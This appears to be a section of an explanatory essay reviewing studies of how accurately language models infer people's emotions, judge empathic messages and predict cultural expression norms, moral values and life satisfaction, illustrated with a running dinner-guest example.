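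*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier emotion datasets, and the writers labelled their own emotions in only one of them. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a more recent competition that also used writers' own labels. American service workers wrote essays over several years and rated the valence and arousal of their feelings each time they wrote.

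Models often do very well when the correct answers come from outsiders rather than the person being read. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people. The correct answers on these tests come from emotion theory or experts. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Gemini 3.5 Flash rated emotions in remarks from therapy sessions. Disgust was among the emotions on which it agreed most closely with six outside raters (intraclass correlation 0.80). This is good evidence that the model recognises disgust that a listener would notice, but a client who hides disgust from the therapist will probably hide it from the raters too.

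*Too Categorical to be Human* cites earlier research in which models predicted third-party appraisals more accurately than self-reported ones.

### When writers supply the answers

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared people's own labels for the emotions in their social media posts with labels from strangers and models. In the study, 123 Americans uploaded 729 of their posts and chose every emotion each post expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six strangers then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. The researchers took the majority answer from each group.

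In the table, precision is the share of the emotions readers named that the author had also chosen. Recall is the share of the author's emotions that readers named. F1 combines the two. All figures are averages across emotions.

| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
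| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The models scored higher than both groups of people, but only because they identified more of the authors' emotions. When the models named an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than readers who resembled the author. The models also labelled only 0.1% of posts neutral, or about one post, while the authors labelled 6.3% neutral.

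Scores were still far from perfect with only seven categories, so many of the errors went beyond confusing similar emotions such as joy and excitement. Some posts didn't contain enough information. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki in a few cheerful words and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. A reader could probably guess the love, but the optimism may have depended on something only the author knew.

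Authors' labels also have problems. The researchers couldn't see how 9.2% of the labels fitted the posts, but kept them because an outsider can't be sure they were wrong. The authors were also labelling posts up to a year old, and were asked what each post expressed, not what they had felt while writing it. Someone who posts a cheerful photograph of a disgusting meal might truthfully choose "amusement" and leave out the nausea.

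Shu and colleagues collected almost 34,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings. They removed the emotion words and asked 14 models to restore them. For example, they removed "afraid" from a post by someone who had won a film role with no acting experience and worried that the director would find out.

GPT-4o found the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar posts with their answers. Exact matching is a harsh standard, because "angry" counts as wrong if the writer put "furious". The researchers therefore also recorded which of eight basic emotions, including disgust, each word involved and whether it was positive or negative. GPT-4o's word fully matched the writer's on this profile in 39% of cases, or 44% with the examples. The task also depends on skill at filling gaps in text, and RoBERTa, a far smaller 2019 model built to do that, found the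 exact word 32% of the time.

The best models often chose milder words for feelings than the writer had, such as "afraid" instead of "terrified". They also overused "anxious" and "frustrated", where people had written more varied words such as "restless", "irritated" and "demoralized". Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help and made most of them worse. It had helped with Gandhi and colleagues' stories about Amy, but those stories stated most of the relevant facts, and reasoning can't supply facts that a Reddit post leaves out.

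The researchers did not test how often people could restore the missing word. They showed three emotion experts 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the writer's had different profiles, without the experts knowing which word was whose. At least two of the three preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and judged the two equally good for 5. There was no majority for the other 22. If answers had been scored against the experts' choices, GPT-4o would have gained marks for almost half of these errors.

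This doesn't show that GPT-4o knew the writers' feelings better than the writers did. When the experts preferred its word, they often said it was more specific or fitted the definition of the emotion better, while their most common reason for preferring the writer's word was that it matched other details in the post. All three experts made the same choice for only 36% of the posts.

### Does a face give more away?

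In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on whether people can infer six emotions, including disgust, from facial movements. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for an observer to rely on these expressions. An angry person may instead cry, laugh or show nothing, and people scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. How people express an emotion also varies with their culture and the situation.

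Two years later, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined studies that had measured both people's emotions and their faces. On average, people showed the full expression predicted for their emotion about 13% of the time, or 23% counting partial expressions. The link was strongest for disgust, so a wrinkled nose is a better clue than most expressions, but its absence is a much weaker clue. If 25% of disgusted guests and 5% of other guests wrinkle their noses, the same Bayesian arithmetic as in the stew example shows that not seeing a wrinkled nose lowers the probability that a guest is disgusted only from 0.20 to 0.16.

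Researchers who defend the idea that cultures share emotional expressions, including Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, replied that studies of six emotions and a few posed faces test it too narrowly. They argue that people express many more than six emotions, often in blends, and use the voice and body as well as the face. In 2021, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to find 16 kinds of expression in about 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each kind tended to appear in particular settings, such as weddings or sports, and they found that about 70% of this pattern was shared across 12 regions of the world.

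That is strong evidence that people in many countries make similar facial movements on similar occasions. It is weaker evidence about feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. The network had learned to classify expressions from the judgements of English-speaking raters in India, so the labels again came from observers. Disgust was not among the 16 expressions.

Systems that analyse voices and video often have the same limitation, since many of their training recordings feature actors performing an emotion on request or have labels supplied by viewers. A system can learn to recognise an actor's disgusted voice almost perfectly and still fail to detect disgust in a guest who hides it by saying "lovely" in a level tone.

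Models that take images don't always use faces well. Adding a picture of the character's face lowered one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores in Gandhi and colleagues' test. In Li and colleagues' study, the models could see the images included in 56% of the posts, but they still agreed only moderately with the people who wrote the posts.

Models can also infer too much from a face. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji found in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* that GPT-4o consistently judged people's competence and trustworthiness from facial features that don't justify such conclusions. The study concerned judgements of character rather than emotion, but a similar tendency could lead a model to infer disgust from someone's naturally downturned mouth.

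### Judging a sympathetic message

Suppose the host texts the guest, "Sorry about the stew! Was it the meat?" An observer could judge how sympathetic this message is, or how the guest feels after reading it. Models have done well at the first task, which is easier.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, a larger number of crowdworkers and three models rated the conversations using four questionnaires with 21 questions in all. They judged, for example, whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice or encouraged the other person to say more. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026 (Northwestern University, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable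 for judging empathic communications*, 2026).

The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and counts large differences more heavily than small ones. The median kappa across the questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowdworkers and the experts. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because its ratings were compared with the median of all three experts, which evens out individual quirks, while each expert's ratings were compared with those of one other expert.

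Gemini did best where the evidence was plainly visible in the text. Its agreement with the experts was 0.86 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, but only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions. Pairs of experts agreed with each other at between 0.35 and 0.51 on that second question. Dismissiveness is harder to detect because the words can be friendly. In one conversation, the supporter replied that we all wish things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as common to everybody, but one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings.

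One of the four sets of conversations came with ratings from the people who received the support. On the six questions these recipients answered, their agreement with the experts was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 with the crowdworkers. Gemini's close agreement with experts is therefore poor evidence that it can infer how a message made somebody feel. But Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers may both have rated the replies generously out of politeness, which would make them appear to agree.

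The host's message contains an apology and a question, but it doesn't determine how the guest will feel. The guest may be relieved that the host isn't offended, or mortified that the host noticed. A message's effect can also depend on who the reader thinks wrote it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues note in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that people feel less heard when they believe a reply came from an AI than when they attribute a comparable reply to a person.

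### Expressing emotions in the United States, Mexico and Chile

A model with no information about a particular person might still predict what is usual in that person's culture. *Expressing Social Emotions* tested this using a survey in which 598 people, about half of them European Americans and half Latin Americans, had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Some were what psychologists call engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, which connect people with others. Others were disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, which assert the individual.

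The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, to answer as people from the United States, Mexico or Chile. The table shows how many models reproduced each of the main patterns.

| Pattern in people's answers | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | 6 of 6 |
| European Americans do the opposite | 0 of 6 |
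| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | 2 of 6 |
| Among positive emotions, the preference for engaging ones is larger for Latin Americans | 0 of 6 |
| Among negative emotions, the preference for disengaging ones is larger for European Americans | 2 of 6 |
| Both groups express positive emotions more than negative ones | 6 of 6 |

The perfect score in the first row is misleading, because every model rated engaging emotions higher for both groups and so would have been right about Latin Americans even without any information about them. All six models were wrong about European Americans, who presumably wrote far more of the training text. The researchers suggest that training chatbots to be agreeable may have made them favour warm, friendly emotions whatever the persona.

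The models contained some of the missing knowledge. Four of the six chose Latin Americans more than half the time when asked directly which group would be more expressive in a given situation. Prompting the models in English instead of Spanish also brought their answers for Mexico and Chile closer, overall, to those people gave. But in direct comparisons of engaging and disengaging emotions, only Gemini corrected its error about European Americans, and only narrowly.

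The models' answers also varied too little, as they did within each emotion in *Too Categorical to be Human*. The researchers measured this by calculating the effective number of ratings in use, which is the number of equally common ratings that would give the same spread. If half the answers are 2 and half are 5, for example, the effective number is 2. On the six-point scale, it was 4.94 for the American participants but averaged 2.79 for the models. Making the models' word choices more random rarely changed the effective number much, and it didn't consistently make their answers more accurate.

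These results depend on a single survey of people, which did not cover disgust or unease. They still give reason to doubt the common assumption that a model will be accurate about a culture if it was trained on enough text from that culture.

### Moral values in 48 countries

A larger comparison does include purity, the moral foundation most closely tied to disgust. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and two colleagues asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about moral values. The questionnaire covered care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity, each rated from 1 to 5. According to Dolan's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (2026), the published study compared the models' estimates with answers from 90,802 people, which the researchers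 had adjusted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia cared about moral matters overall, and underestimated how much people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia did. They tended to underestimate concern for purity and equality in most countries, and to overestimate concern for care and authority in Western ones. The total error across all six values, counting both overestimates and underestimates, was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

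The models that Kirgis tested were also lenient about purity, but they were giving their own judgements. Here the models had to predict other people's answers, and they still gave purity too little weight. If purity matters as much to verdicts in Morocco or Indonesia as it does elsewhere, a model with this bias would underestimate how many people there would condemn the family that ate its dog.

Language does not explain the gap. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries, using languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models again underestimated non-Western moral concern. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) also asked a model for moral judgements in several languages and found that its answers fitted Western countries best. The text available in a language may matter more than the language itself. Atari suggests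 that models may be more accurate about countries with greater press freedom, such as Sweden.

Part of the gap could come from how people use rating scales. In some countries, people agree with survey statements more readily, regardless of content. A model that didn't allow for this would seem to underestimate every moral value there. But this tendency wouldn't explain why the models overestimated some values and underestimated others in the same country, because the same people rated all six values. The participants also answered online, so they may be better educated and more internationally connected than other people in their countries.

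The study doesn't show that models are worse at this than people. Atari points out that American liberals and conservatives misjudge each other's values in predictable ways, and an average Canadian's estimates for Morocco might be no better than GPT-4o's. But a person who has never been to Morocco will usually admit it, while a chatbot may give its estimate without a similar warning.

### Right about the average, wrong about the person

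Even a perfect estimate for Morocco as a whole would be a poor guide to any one Moroccan. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models details such as income, health, values and religious beliefs for 64,000 people in 64 countries, and asked the models to estimate each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10.

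The models' average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points. A simple statistical formula, fitted to other people's answers in the same survey, had an average error of 1.37. The formula had an advantage, because the models never saw any answers. Its error even with that advantage suggests that dozens of facts about people leave out much of what makes them satisfied.

Errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. The models also underestimated the differences between countries. Once the researchers had accounted for differences in income, health and other circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models predicted that most countries would be within half a point of the United States. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than Americans in similar circumstances, but the models predicted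 that they would be about equally satisfied or less so.

Correcting the country averages would help less than one might expect. Suppose guests rate their disgust at a dish, and the ratings have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If a model gives the same prediction for everyone, its average squared error is

(prediction − average)² + (standard deviation)²

A model that predicts 5 has an average squared error of 1 + 4 = 5, so its typical error is the square root of 5, or about 2.24 points. A model that predicts 4, the true average, has a typical error of 2 points. Predicting the average exactly removes only about a tenth of the error, because the rest comes from differences between guests.

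Cultural differences are often small compared with differences within a culture. In another invented example, Chileans average 4.5 for expressing friendliness and Americans average 4.0, and each group's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3. If a model compares one random Chilean with one random American and always predicts that the Chilean expresses more friendliness, it will be wrong 39% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, even though it has both averages exactly right.

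Predictions about several reactions at once are even less likely to fit one person. Suppose that 60% of guests have the usual reaction to each of five dishes, and that their reactions to different dishes are unrelated. A model that always predicts the usual reaction will be right about most guests for each dish, but it will be right about all five dishes for only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of guests.

The models' accuracy barely improved when Li and colleagues told them each author's age group, gender and race. Information about the individual seems more useful, as Fawaz and colleagues found with people's earlier answers about privacy. Similarly, a model could probably predict which dishes a guest will refuse better from their past refusals than from their nationality.
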